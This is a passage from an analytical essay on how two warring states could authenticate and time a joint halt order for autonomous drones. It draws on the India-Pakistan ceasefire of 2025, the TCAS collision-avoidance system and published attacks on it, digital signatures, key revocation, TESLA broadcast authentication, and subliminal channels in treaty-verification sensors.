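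Even and colleagues mention a more passive trustee, a "cancellation center". A signed contract becomes binding only if neither party cancels it there within a set period. Using one for a halt would bring back the original problem, because a command post that receives nothing from the center can't tell whether nobody has cancelled or someone is jamming the signal.

None of these methods makes State B's drones obey the message that State B has signed.

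### Fixing the time in advance

The coordinated attack proof assumes that both sides keep fighting if no message arrives. The two states could instead have their weapons stop by default. They might borrow Musandu's idea of a built-in timetable and agree in peacetime that every listed weapon will hold fire for the first five minutes of each hour. At 03:00 both sides know that the pause has begun, and each knows that the other knows. Halpern and Moses allow this exception for clocks. A strike lease, a permission to attack that lapses unless a fresh message renews it, also stops attacks when no message arrives.

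The pause must not depend on any message. If either side could cancel it by radio, the cancellation might be lost, and one side would hold fire while the other attacked. But a fixed pause is easy to exploit, since State B can plan to move its artillery at 03:00 every night.

To halt a fight in progress, the leaders can agree on a time by telephone and use the interval to reach their own forces. The call does not create common knowledge under the strict definition, but Gonczarowski and Moses observe that a few seconds into an online meeting, nobody has reason to doubt that the others heard its opening words. Getting the order to the weapons is harder. Halpern and Moses calculate a safe time by adding the longest possible delay and the largest possible difference between clocks to the time of sending. If an order goes out at 02:12:00, takes at most five minutes, and the clocks agree to within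 two seconds, every receiver will have it by 02:17:02 on its own clock. Starting the ceasefire at 02:20 leaves almost three minutes to spare.

The formula still requires every message to arrive. Jamming will block some of them, so the governments have to give up the demand that no unit ever stops alone and accept that some will stop late.

On May 10, 2025, India and Pakistan agreed to stop firing at a set time later that day. They had exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire for four days, which Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, call the worst direct fighting between the two countries since 1999. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said that Pakistan's director general of military operations telephoned his Indian counterpart at 15:35 Indian time. Dawn reported that the two officers agreed to stop all firing on land, in the air and at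 sea at 17:00 (16:30 in Pakistan), which gave each army 85 minutes from the call to pass the order down.

The first ceasefire violations came about three hours after the announcement, according to Free Press Journal's *Drone Attacks, Blackouts & Red Alerts*. The Quint's *India-Pakistan LIVE Updates* (2025) reported that Indian forces intercepted drones in Srinagar and Udhampur and that there were blackouts in several cities. Both Indian outlets blamed Pakistan, but each country accused the other, and people on both sides of the line that divides Kashmir described heavy fire. The firing subsided by Sunday morning, according to OPB's *India and Pakistan ceasefire shaken by overnight fighting in disputed Kashmir region* (2025). Nobody reported explosions the following night, according to Syriac Press' *Pakistan India ceasefire holds* (2025).

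These reports do not establish whether the drones were already in the air at the deadline or were part of new attacks. Three hours is a long flight for a small drone, so some probably took off after the deadline. The ceasefire held despite the drones. It also held when the next call between the two officers was delayed from noon to the evening of May 12, as Firstpost's *India-Pakistan Ceasefire LIVE* (2025) reported.

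The two armies never had the certainty that the generals in the valley demand. They could probably manage without it because a night of drones and shelling, though dangerous, was not going to decide the war. Their loss from stopping alone for a few hours was far smaller than the 9 in the payoff table. State A and State B have much less time, since an 85-minute interval would outlast their whole battle. They would need a lead time of perhaps five or ten minutes, and a single wave of drones arriving after the deadline could do serious damage.

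### Stopping in steps

Another approach is to reduce how much a state would lose by stopping alone. Instead of halting everything at 02:20, State A and State B could first halt their ground robots, then the drones far from the border, and last the drones in contact with the enemy. If State A would lose only as much by stopping its ground robots alone as it would gain from a joint stop, it needs to be just over 50 percent confident that State B will follow, compared with 90 percent for the full halt. After each step, State A can look for evidence that State B has done the same.

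The coordinated attack proof still applies to each step, so the governments never become certain, but they stop treating a single failure as a disaster. However, a sequence has more places to fail. If each of five steps has a 95 percent chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 77 percent. The drones in contact, which do most of the killing, also keep fighting the longest. And State B could accept the early steps, move the freed crews and ammunition to the front, and refuse the last step.

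The steps should come from a short list in the codebook rather than from a sliding scale. Morris and Shin found that sliding scales are surprisingly hard to coordinate. In their example, two friends want to meet on a long street, at one end in dry weather and at the other in wet weather. One friend can see the weather, while the other has a forecast that is almost always right. Each can stand anywhere on the street and tries to match the other's position, so even a tiny error rate pulls their dry-weather and wet-weather positions together. The only stable arrangement is to meet at the same spot whatever the weather. Two armies could have the same trouble if each reduced its attacks gradually as its own sensors showed the fighting dying down, although their goals would differ from those of two friends. The escalation metric that Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose would allow something like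 this gradual reduction.

### Stopping first for a short trial

One government could also stop first. State A announces in a signed message that its drones will hold fire from 02:20 to 02:22, and that it will extend the halt if State B's drones also stop. This drops the requirements that both sides stop together and that neither ever stops alone. State B no longer has to guess whether State A will stop, because it can watch State A's drones.

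The trial limits what State A can lose. Suppose State A would lose 9 by stopping alone for the full two hours, and that the losses build up evenly. It would then lose 0.15 in two minutes, so the trial is worth running if State A thinks State B is more than about 13 percent likely to follow. In practice the losses would not build up evenly, because State A's drones are closest to the enemy when the trial begins, and two minutes may be enough for State B to destroy most of them. State A could reduce this risk by first pulling its drones back a few kilometres, or by running the trial on a short stretch of the border.

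Each government may also prefer to let the other go first. They could settle this in the codebook, for example by giving the first trial to whichever state's weapon crossed the line. In the border case, however, State A would then have to admit that the patrol drone was its own. The trial has to be long enough for State B to receive the announcement, stop its drones and let State A see that they have stopped. If State B's order takes three minutes to reach its drones, a two-minute trial will fail even though both governments want it to succeed.

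## How aircraft collision-avoidance systems agree on who climbs and who descends

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) lets airliners coordinate an emergency manoeuvre within seconds, even when they belong to different companies and carry electronics from different manufacturers. When two airliners fly towards each other, their computers exchange radio messages, and then one crew hears an instruction to climb and the other to descend. TCAS II is the best working example of machines with different owners agreeing on a joint action faster than people could.

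TCAS is a last resort for when air traffic controllers fail to keep two aircraft apart. Engineers began looking for such a system after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and Congress required it on larger airliners in US airspace after another collision in 1986. Some early designs did not rely on cooperation between the aircraft, but the FAA, the American aviation regulator, says they proved impractical, largely because two aircraft have to dodge in opposite directions and need a reliable link to coordinate.

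### One encounter, step by step

Suppose an eastbound and a westbound airliner are flying straight at each other at 30,000 feet, each at 450 knots. The distance between them shrinks at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile (about 460 metres) every second.

Each aircraft carries a transponder, a radio that automatically answers queries and broadcasts the aircraft's unique 24-bit address. Once the eastbound jet's TCAS has received the westbound jet's address, it queries that transponder about once a second, and each reply contains the westbound jet's altitude. TCAS calculates the distance from how long the reply takes to arrive. The transponder waits 128 microseconds before it answers, so TCAS subtracts that delay to get the signal's round-trip travel time. If the reply arrives 276 microseconds after the query, the westbound jet is 12 nautical miles away.

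TCAS then divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time to closest approach. Covering twelve nautical miles at 900 knots takes 48 seconds, the threshold for a traffic advisory at this altitude. A voice calls "Traffic, traffic" and the crew start looking for the other aircraft. At 35 seconds TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". Both alerts also require the two aircraft to be close in altitude or converging on the same one.

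Measuring danger in seconds gives fast aircraft a warning from farther away, but it could miss an aircraft drifting slowly closer. TCAS therefore also has a fixed distance limit, which is 1.1 nautical miles for a resolution advisory at 30,000 feet. The time limits are shorter at lower altitudes, falling to 15 seconds just above 1,000 feet, because longer warnings would produce more unnecessary alerts.

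To choose a direction, the eastbound jet's computer projects the other aircraft's path and compares a climb with a descent. It assumes its pilots will react within five seconds and climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. It selects the direction that leaves more vertical distance at closest approach, but avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get 600 feet of separation without doing so.

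Suppose one jet's computer chooses first and selects a climb. It sends the other jet a message that rules out a climb, and repeats the message every second while the advisory lasts. The other jet's computer checks for such a message before choosing, finds one and selects a descent. The message restricts only the direction, so the second computer still works out how fast to descend.

Usually one computer detects the threat slightly before the other and sends its choice to climb or descend, and the other computer then selects the opposite. Occasionally both detect the threat at the same moment, and both may select a climb. The computer on the aircraft with the higher address then switches to a descent. If the eastbound jet's address is 5,000,000 and the westbound jet's is 9,000,000, the westbound jet descends. This needs no further negotiation, because each computer already has both addresses.

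The encounter could run as follows if the eastbound jet's computer is one second ahead. The times come from the simple formula and assume the standard pilot response.

| Seconds to closest approach | Distance (nautical miles) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 12 | Both crews hear "Traffic, traffic" |
| 35 | 8.75 | The eastbound jet's computer selects a climb and sends a message that rules out a climb for the other |
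| 34 | 8.5 | The westbound jet's computer selects a descent |
| 30 | 7.5 | The eastbound crew start to climb, and the westbound crew start to descend a second later |
| 16 | 4 | The jets are 600 feet apart vertically, and both crews hear "Level off, level off" |

If the westbound crew did nothing, the eastbound jet would still reach 600 feet of separation with about four seconds to spare. Each aircraft can therefore act without being certain what the other will do. Repeating messages could never provide that certainty, for the same reason that confirmations could not help the two generals. When no message arrives, a TCAS computer chooses whether to climb or descend as if the other aircraft had no TCAS, and the two computers often choose opposite directions anyway because of the aircraft's relative positions.

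The FAA's safety studies estimated that TCAS would cut near-collisions to less than a tenth of the number without it, even though it would cause a few itself. That estimate is for air traffic, and a drone battle would be far more crowded. TCAS's designers planned for up to 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. In the border case, with 300 drones spread evenly along the forty kilometres of front, a drone in the middle would have about 140 others within that distance. All TCAS units share the same two frequencies, so each must transmit less often and at lower power as their number grows. A stand-down can avoid this congestion by sending one message to all the drones instead of having each pair negotiate.

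### The Überlingen collision

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. A controller had told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, their TCAS instructed them to climb, while the cargo jet's TCAS instructed its crew to descend. Both aircraft descended because the Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed its TCAS.

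The two computers had agreed on a safe pair of manoeuvres. The accident happened because the Russian crew had two sources of orders, and the rules of the time did not make clear enough which took priority. The rules now explicitly require pilots to obey a resolution advisory immediately, even if it contradicts the controller, according to *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on TCAS. Under FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond to an advisory takes on responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart.

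The software then in use, version 7.0, also had a weakness. It could reverse an advisory during an encounter, but it performed badly when two aircraft close in altitude were both climbing or both descending because one crew was disobeying its advisory. A near-collision in Japan in 2001 had also involved a crew who manoeuvred against their advisory. Version 7.1 recognises this situation and can reverse both instructions, so an obedient crew in the cargo jet's position would hear "Climb, climb now". The standard for version 7.1 was approved in June 2008, almost six years after the collision.

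The same update replaced the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". The old instruction always meant that pilots should climb or descend more slowly, but some climbed or descended faster instead. Leveling off is often more than the situation requires, but the designers accepted that to make the instruction unambiguous. A stand-down codebook should probably do the same and use "hold fire" rather than an order with several degrees of restraint.

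State A and State B would also have to agree on which order prevails. Suppose a drone accepts a joint halt at 02:20, and at 02:21 its brigade commander orders it to continue an attack. If one side's drones follow the halt and the other side's follow their commanders, the result would resemble the Überlingen collision. The halt should take priority until it expires or a government ends it with the agreed notice, because the commander's own government has signed it. Airlines can rely on such a rule because every crew trains for it and regulators enforce it, but either state could secretly change the priority in its own drones.

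### False aircraft in the laboratory and over Washington

TCAS cannot check who sent a message. In *On a Collision Course*, Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024) carried out the first working radio attacks on a certified TCAS unit, inside a shielded enclosure and with an equipment budget of roughly $10,000. They made non-existent aircraft appear on a collision course, and the unit issued resolution advisories in response. They estimated that an attacker could do this from up to 4.2 kilometres away. They also disabled resolution advisories by imitating a ground station.

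Earlier attempts to fake an aircraft had failed because the false aircraft has to reply fast enough to appear at a believable distance. The timing measurement had been protecting the system, although engineers designed it for navigation, not security. The tie-break gave no protection because an attacker can give the false aircraft an address that wins.

The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, published an advisory on both flaws, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, on January 21, 2025. CISA reported that newer equipment could fix the flaw that let an attacker disable the system's advisories, but that there was no remedy for the flaw that let an attacker create false aircraft. It judged both flaws unlikely to be exploited outside a laboratory.

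Less than six weeks later, on the morning of March 1, crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington began receiving alerts about an aircraft that no pilot saw and that did not appear on controllers' radar. *Unknown Target* reconstructs the events from public recordings of the radio traffic and position broadcasts from the affected aircraft. Over about three hours, eight crews reported resolution advisories. The intruder stayed at the same altitude, and in half of the readings it seemed to be within about 370 metres. The affected aircraft came from two manufacturers and dated from 2004 to 2021, so a shared equipment fault is very unlikely. Longo and colleagues argue that a transmitter on the ground was simulating the intruder.

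Senator Ted Cruz said the alerts occurred because the Secret Service and the Navy had been testing anti-drone technology on a frequency similar to that of the aircraft's warning systems, despite a warning from the FAA (Fortune, 2025). The Secret Service replied that it "did not conduct any drone system testing" in the Washington area that day, according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* (2025).

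According to a U.S. House of Representatives letter (2025) from Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrats on two committees, FAA officials told congressional staff that their radio spectrum analysis traced the alerts to Secret Service counter-drone equipment at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the equipment for use only with filters and within certain frequencies, but found that the Secret Service had operated it outside those limits. There were ten resolution advisories and three abandoned landings in the first week of March, according to the letter.

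Counter-drone equipment is therefore the best-supported cause. The Secret Service's denial covers only testing, and the letter includes a question about whether the equipment was on for a test or because of a suspected drone. Shepardson (2026), in *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights in 2025*, still attributed the testing explanation to the FAA and Cruz almost a year later. *Unknown Target* describes the events as consistent with a deliberate cyberattack, but also notes that a counter-drone system could create false aircraft to keep others out of protected airspace. Nobody has published evidence that anyone meant to target the airliners.

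Both explanations are a problem for a stand-down signal. Around Washington, a single badly operated system apparently disrupted landings for three hours in peacetime. In the border case, both armies would run counter-drone transmitters at full power along the whole front, so a drone's receiver would have to reject accidental signals as well as deliberate forgeries.

### ACAS X and uncrewed aircraft

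The successor to TCAS II is a family of systems called ACAS X. TCAS II follows rules that engineers wrote by hand, while ACAS X looks up each action in tables computed in advance from models of how encounters unfold. Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level* lists Xa for large airliners, Xo for special operations, Xu for uncrewed fixed-wing aircraft, and Xr for helicopters and other rotorcraft, crewed or uncrewed. The new systems can also recommend turns, which TCAS II cannot.

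ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, accepts ACAS X as an alternative to TCAS II and expects it to produce fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals. It describes the two as fully interoperable, so an aircraft with the new system can coordinate with one that has the old. A stand-down protocol would need the same compatibility between versions, since two armies would not update all their drones at the same time.

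However, compatibility can preserve old weaknesses. To explain the Washington alerts, *Unknown Target* proposes a method that exploits TCAS's continued support for an older type of transponder. ACAS X fixes only one of the two flaws in CISA's advisory. *On a Collision Course* also cites simulated attacks on ACAS X in which false aircraft triggered alerts in 44 to 79 percent of cases.

In 2024, Longo and colleagues described ACAS X as not yet operational and expected it to be introduced in the 2030s, with TCAS remaining in use for decades afterwards. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National, killing 67 people and increasing the pressure for change. The collision happened below about 1,000 feet, where TCAS issues no resolution advisories. AVBrief's *NTSB Final Report on DCA Collision Drops* reported that investigators found ACAS Xr would have given the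 airline crew about eight seconds to react instead of one.

The FAA has not committed to requiring ACAS X, and wide use could be years away, according to The Air Current. A bill before Congress would, by the House Armed Services Committee's summary, set up a committee to study such a requirement for airliners that must now carry TCAS. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, objected that the bill does not fully carry out its recommendations. The recommendations were still open on July 27, 2026, according to *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (Homendy, 2026).

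The versions of these collision-avoidance systems for uncrewed aircraft are the closest thing in aviation to a shared protocol for drones, but they keep aircraft apart and have no command to stop an attack.

### How far the comparison with weapons holds

Four manufacturers make TCAS II equipment that works together because they all build to one published specification. State A and State B could likewise agree on a specification for stand-down receivers and have their own factories build them, without sharing any other part of a drone's design.

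Aviation's way of testing is also worth copying. When Piedmont Airlines first flew TCAS in 1982, the unit recorded its advisories for about 900 hours without showing them to the pilots, who used the display only in a later trial. Two armies could likewise fit receivers that log each practice halt message without obeying it, and measure how often messages arrive and how often something else triggers the receiver.

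Certification is harder to apply to opposing forces. A regulator can inspect an airliner's TCAS, and passengers of every airline benefit. State A could certify its own drones, but State B would have little reason to believe the certificate unless its own engineers or a neutral body could examine the drones, which few armies would allow.

A tie-break would be useful when each state sends a proposal before receiving the other's. If State A proposes to stop at 02:20 and State B proposes 02:25, a rule agreed in peacetime can select one without another round of messages, provided both proposals arrived. TCAS can give priority to the aircraft with the lower address because neither crew cares whether it climbs or descends. But if one state's proposal always won, that state could time every halt to suit its own attacks. Priority could alternate, for example with State A's proposal winning on even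 dates and State B's on odd ones.

The comparison fails because both aircrews could die if their manoeuvres conflict, and a crew that lied about its direction would risk hitting the aircraft it had deceived. In the border case, either government could gain by breaking its promise and destroying a fleet that has stopped.

An airliner that climbs can save both aircraft even if the other crew do nothing, whereas an army that stops fighting when its opponent doesn't exposes itself to attack. TCAS can also check the other aircraft's altitude every second and reverse its advice during the encounter, but a drone destroyed during a false halt cannot be recovered.

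These differences make TCAS a poor guide to securing a stand-down signal. Its record shows that machines can coordinate quickly when almost nobody is trying to deceive them. A stand-down signal would operate between two armies, each trying to disable the other's drones, and forging the signal would be one of the cheapest ways to do that.

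## Proving that a signal is genuine when the parties are enemies

An army usually protects its orders with a secret key that both the command post and the weapon hold. The command post combines the order with the key to produce a short authentication code, and the weapon repeats the calculation and compares the results. This works when one side owns both ends of the link, as with the one-time codes used to destroy a stray test missile. It fails between State A and State B because anyone who has the key needed to check a code can also use it to make one.

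*Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes a commander who sends a three-digit number, which his subordinate accepts only if dividing it by 337 leaves a secret remainder, such as 12. An outsider has one chance in 337 of guessing a valid number. Longer numbers would make guessing hopeless for an outsider, but the subordinate could still write valid orders himself because he knows the remainder.

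With shared keys, a joint halt would become a direct halt. State B's drones would need State A's key to check State A's approval, and State B could use that key to forge the approval and stop State A's drones alone. If a halt was a trick, each government could accuse the other of writing it. Every drone would also carry the keys, so an armed group that shot one down might learn how to stop both fleets.

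Digital signatures avoid these problems because the drones carry only public keys. Mukhortova and Afonin's *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data* compares the two methods for inspectors sending readings from a suspected nuclear test site. Shared-key codes are faster and need no system for issuing certificates, but only a signature prevents the sender from later denying the message. The paper recommends shared keys for bulk data and signatures for critical evidence. A stand-down order is short, rare and critical, so a shared key's extra speed hardly matters.

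### How a drone checks a joint halt

To sign the sample message, the two general staffs' computers first convert the agreed text into the same string of bytes. If the two sides encoded the expiry time differently, one signature would fail verification and the drones would reject the message. Each side then signs the string with its own secret key, and either side's transmitters can broadcast the result.

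A drone that receives the message could run these checks in order, with the quickest first so that a flood of junk messages does not tie up its processor:

1. The message is a live order, and its number is higher than any the drone has already accepted for event 17.
2. The halt has not expired, which means that the drone's clock shows a time before 04:20:00 UTC on March 14, 2027.
3. The drone is on the list of weapons, and either the drone or its target is inside the strip along the border.
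4. State A's signature fits the message and the public key for State A in the drone's memory.
5. State B's signature fits the message and the public key for State B.

If every check succeeds, the drone enters its safe state at 02:20, or immediately if 02:20 has passed. If either signature fails, it ignores the message and continues its attack. It must not record the new message number until it has verified both signatures. Otherwise an enemy could send a forgery numbered 999,999, and the drone would reject every genuine message that followed.

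The label "live, not a test" is part of the signed text, so nobody can record an exercise message and turn it into a real order. But two valid signatures prove only that someone used both secret keys on this text, not that the right officers used them or that State B will keep its promise.

### Exchanging, replacing and cancelling keys

The governments should exchange public keys before a war, while their delegations can still meet. Each side generates a secret key and a matching public key inside a sealed device that never releases the secret key, then gives the public key to the other side. The public key can be seen by anyone, but a spy who replaced State B's key with his own in transit could later sign as State B. The embassies should therefore compare the keys again by a separate route. Each side should also sign a random number that the other has just chosen, to prove that it holds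 the matching secret key.

Each state then loads both public keys into its own weapons. It has to protect the keys from alteration, since anyone who can change them in a drone can decide whose orders it obeys.

The keys also need regular replacement, although a drone may spend years in a crate. The usual solution is two levels of keys. A master key stays in a vault and signs only new working keys, and the working keys sign the halts. The signed statement that introduces a working key is called a certificate. A drone can keep the two master public keys permanently and load the current certificates shortly before take-off. Sending certificates by radio with each halt would greatly increase the amount of data to transmit. *A next generation protective emblem* gives the size of a certificate in the format used for websites as one to two kilobytes, five to ten times the size of the whole sample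 message.

The second signature protects against an outsider who steals one key. But State B already has its own key, so if it stole State A's working key, it could forge a complete joint halt. State A must therefore be able to revoke its working key with a message signed with its master key.

Fainchtein and colleagues require systems that authorise digital emblems to allow for stolen keys, for example through revocation or credentials that expire quickly. Quick expiry suits drones better, because jamming may keep a revocation message from reaching them in flight. The two governments could exchange a year's certificates in advance, each valid for one day, and load only the current ones. A stolen key would then be useless the next day, even against a drone that had received no notice of the theft.

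However, State A could abuse revocation by signing a halt, changing its mind and claiming that a thief had signed it. To prevent this, the codebook could include a rule that revoking a key blocks new orders but does not cancel a halt that has begun. State A would then have to give the usual 30 minutes' notice to end the halt even if State B really had forged it, and State A's drones would sit idle in the meantime. A shorter notice period would reduce that danger but leave honest governments less time to pull back their drones before fighting resumes.

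### Captured drones and the officers who sign

If State B captures one of State A's drones, it finds only public keys that it already has. It can still search the receiver's software for mistakes, and a single mistake could affect every drone of that model. The devices that hold the secret keys need much stronger protection, including a way to destroy the key if someone forces them open. Designers of American nuclear control devices faced the same problem. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes tests in which one-millimetre fragments of a chip survived the charge meant to destroy it, so the software now stores each key as two components more than a millimetre apart on the chip.

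No single officer should be able to sign a halt. In 1979 Blakley and Shamir independently invented secret sharing, which splits a key among several people. Suppose the key is 7, the height at which the line y = 3x + 7 crosses the vertical axis of a graph. The first officer receives the point (1, 10), the second (2, 13) and the third (3, 16). Infinitely many lines pass through any one point, so an officer acting alone learns nothing about the key. Any two officers can combine their points to draw the line and find the key.

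With a threshold signature, each officer's device produces part of a signature, and the parts combine into an ordinary one, so the complete key never exists in one place. The drone checks the combined signature in the usual way, regardless of how many officers took part. If any two of seven officers could sign, signing would still be possible after the loss of five of them.

Extra officers help only if each one reads the order. Two officers who each sign because the other has signed are little better than one. *Nuclear Command and Control* says the US Air Force assumed that if one person misses an error one time in ten, five people will all miss it only once in 100,000 times. But in 2007 the Air Force mistakenly flew six missiles with live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana because people at several stages skipped their checks.

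### Replay and delayed keys

Replaying a recorded halt message is harmless while the halt is in force, because it only helps the message reach more drones. Once the halt expires at 04:20, the recording is useless. Message numbers offer less protection than the expiry time, because a newly launched drone has no record of earlier messages unless its crew loads one.

The expiry time works only if the drone's clock is right. If State B can set the clock back a day with false satellite signals, the drone will accept yesterday's halt signal. The drone should therefore carry its own clock, set before take-off, and reject any large correction from outside.

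A receiver with an accurate clock can also authenticate broadcasts using a method called TESLA. The sender attaches an ordinary authentication code, made with a key only it knows, and publishes the key a little later. By the time the enemy learns the key, receivers no longer accept new messages made with it. Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, authenticates its signals this way.

Suppose State A divides time into ten-second slots. It picks a random key for slot 1,000 and puts it through a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. The result is the key for slot 999. State A repeats the process down to slot 0 and loads the slot 0 key into its drones.

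In slot 37, State A broadcasts a message with a code made from key 37. The drone stores the message but cannot check it until State A publishes key 37 in slot 39. The drone then applies the one-way function 37 times to the published key. If the result matches the slot 0 key, key 37 is genuine and the drone can use it to check the stored message. If jamming blocks the broadcast of key 37, the drone can calculate it from any later key it receives.

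TESLA codes can be 16 bytes or shorter, compared with 64 bytes for a typical signature, and a simple processor can check them quickly. But the drone must be sure that the message arrived before State A published the key. With these slots, if the drone's clock is more than ten seconds slow, State B could forge a message with a key that State A has just published.

TESLA is also a poor way to approve a joint halt, because State B could send its approval, wait to see how its attack went, and then withhold the key. Even if State B publishes the key, anyone can then use it to make codes, so the message no longer proves to outsiders who sent it. The governments should digitally sign the halt and use TESLA, if at all, for short repeated messages confirming that the halt is still in force.

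### Treaty sensors on the other side's territory

Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, spent nearly two decades on a similar problem. A treaty limiting nuclear tests would let each country (the monitor) place seismometers at the other's (the host's) test sites. The monitor feared that the host would alter the readings to hide a test. The host feared that the monitor's equipment would send home more than seismic readings, so it wanted to read everything the equipment sent.

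Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains that the host needed the shared key to read messages but could also use it to forge them. The monitor could release each key just after sending the message, much as TESLA does. But the host then had to trust the monitor until the key arrived, and a long message might reveal a great deal in that time. Using two keys removed the wait, because the host held the reading key in advance and could inspect each message before passing it on, but could not create one.

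Sandia's engineers also had to protect the sensors. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, they put the seismometers in a steel tube, lowered it into a drill hole and filled the hole with concrete, so the instruments would detect most attempts to tamper with them. A party could still disown an embarrassing message by claiming that the official who held the key had defected and forged it. The sensor package therefore had to generate its own key after both sides had sealed it. Each side might also distrust equipment the other had built, so one proposal was for the builder to supply several devices and let the other side dismantle a sample.

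Simmons described the finished solution in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988). The solution links two or more separate authentication channels, so that each participant has to trust only the part it supplied. Nobody can forge the data undetected unless all the participants conspire, and an outside arbiter can check the result. The method protects only against tampering with the data and assumes that the sensors measure accurately.

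A joint halt uses the same principle, since each side relies on its own key to prevent a false halt. But neither army would let the other inspect its command posts, whereas both sides could seal a seismometer and bury it in concrete. The two governments could at least build and seal their signing devices together, and have each device generate its key in front of both delegations. This would make the defection excuse much harder to use.

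### Hidden messages inside signatures

The host's fear of hidden messages was justified. During the Carter administration, the United States considered moving 100 missiles secretly among 1,000 silos, so that the Soviet Union could not destroy them all without attacking every silo. To prove that there were only 100, a Soviet sensor in each silo would send Moscow a signed report of whether the silo held a missile. If each sensor could hide ten bits in its report, it could identify its silo, because ten bits distinguish 1,024 possibilities, and Moscow would know where the missiles were.

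Many signature schemes can carry those ten bits. They use a new random number for each signature, so one message has a vast number of valid signatures. A dishonest device can keep trying random numbers until ten agreed bits of the signature match the silo's number, which takes about a thousand attempts on average.

Simmons found a way to hide much more in a scheme invented by ElGamal. There a signature on a message *m* consists of two numbers, *x* and *y*, that satisfy

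*m* = *ux* + *ry* (mod *p* − 1)

Here *u* is the secret key, *r* is the random number, *x* is calculated from *r*, and *p* is a public prime number. The sender can replace *r* with a secret message. An accomplice who knows *u* can solve the equation for *r* and read the message, while everyone else sees only a valid signature. The hidden message can be as long as the open one.

State B could use the same method to hide a message in its signature on a halt order. State A would broadcast that signature along the whole front and keep the channel free of jamming. With ten hidden bits, State B could tell its cut-off units which of 1,024 prearranged orders to follow when the halt ends.

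*Nuclear Command and Control* recommends a fully deterministic scheme such as RSA, in which each message has only one valid signature. Desmedt's *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* proposes signatures that provably leave no room for hidden messages and discusses their use in treaty verification. Ed25519, a widely used elliptic-curve scheme, also calculates its random number by a fixed rule, but a receiver can't tell whether the signer followed the rule. An RSA signature takes at least 256 bytes at current key sizes, compared with 64 for Ed25519. The longer signature is probably not worth using for a stand-down, because State B could pass a few bits to its units in other ways, such as through its choice of start time.

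### Signed data and signed commands in the test-ban network

The network that monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty now uses digital signatures on a large scale. The treaty has not entered into force, but by June 30, 2025, its organisation had installed 301 of a planned 321 stations, according to CTBTO (2025). The stations monitor for explosions underground, underwater and in the air, and collect traces of radioactivity. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), a Sandia report, recommended public-key methods because many governments must be able to trust the same readings.

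Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes the procedure. A security token at each station generates the station's keys. The public key goes to a certificate authority, which issues a certificate. Certificates that are no longer valid go on a revocation list. The station attaches an elliptic-curve signature to its data, and the international data centre and national centres check it. If the signature fails, the international centre does not use the data to detect events.

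The treaty organisation must also sign the remote commands it sends to stations, such as orders to calibrate instruments or replace keys, and a station has to authenticate each command before acting on it. The network is a useful precedent for a halt ordered by a third party, because each station is a machine on a state's territory that carries out signed commands from an international body.

In addition to signatures, the network has switches on the locked vaults that report any intrusion. Analysts also compare each station's readings with those from the rest of the network, which could expose a false signal that carries a valid signature. A drone that receives a halt signal has no comparable network to consult and may have only seconds to decide whether to obey.

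Such a system needs regular human upkeep. In April 2026 the treaty organisation held a three-day course in Austria on generating keys and requesting and installing certificates, according to CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*. The two armies would need similar training for the crews who prepare thousands of drones, because a drone loaded with an expired certificate would reject every halt signal.

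A failed signature also does far less harm in the test-ban network than in an automated ceasefire. The data centre can set some readings aside and rely on other stations, but a drone that wrongly rejects a halt signal keeps attacking.

### A red cross that software can check

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is working on a digital version of the red cross. It would mark hospital servers and other protected computer systems, and hackers working for an army could check the mark before attacking. The IETF's working group began in July 2025, according to D'Cunha and Vignati in *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem*. Both work for the International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants the emblem to have no central controlling body. The drafts were still at an early stage in July 2026, when the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* page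 listed one adopted document, on use cases and requirements, and five related drafts.

*ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026) describes a system called ADEM, short for Authentic Digital Emblem. A hospital publishes a signed emblem that lists the internet addresses it covers and the times when protection begins and ends. An authority, such as the hospital's government, signs an endorsement of the hospital's key, which can limit which addresses the hospital may mark and how long each emblem may last. An attacker checks the chain of signatures from the emblem back to an authority that the attacker trusts.

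Attackers choose which authorities to trust. A military unit might start with the keys of its own government and its allies. ADEM's checks can return one of eight results, ranging from an unsigned emblem to one endorsed by a trusted authority. Linker strongly advises against accepting an emblem signed only by an unknown key, unless the attacker can confirm the key another way.

ADEM also requires organisations to record their main keys in the public logs that already track website certificates, so an organisation can't show different keys to different people or later deny having used one. The two governments could record their master keys in a similar log, which would expose a government that gave a mediator one key and its enemy another. But ADEM lets each party choose which authorities to trust, which would not suit a joint halt. If State A's drones trusted different keys from State B's,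 a single message might stop only one fleet.

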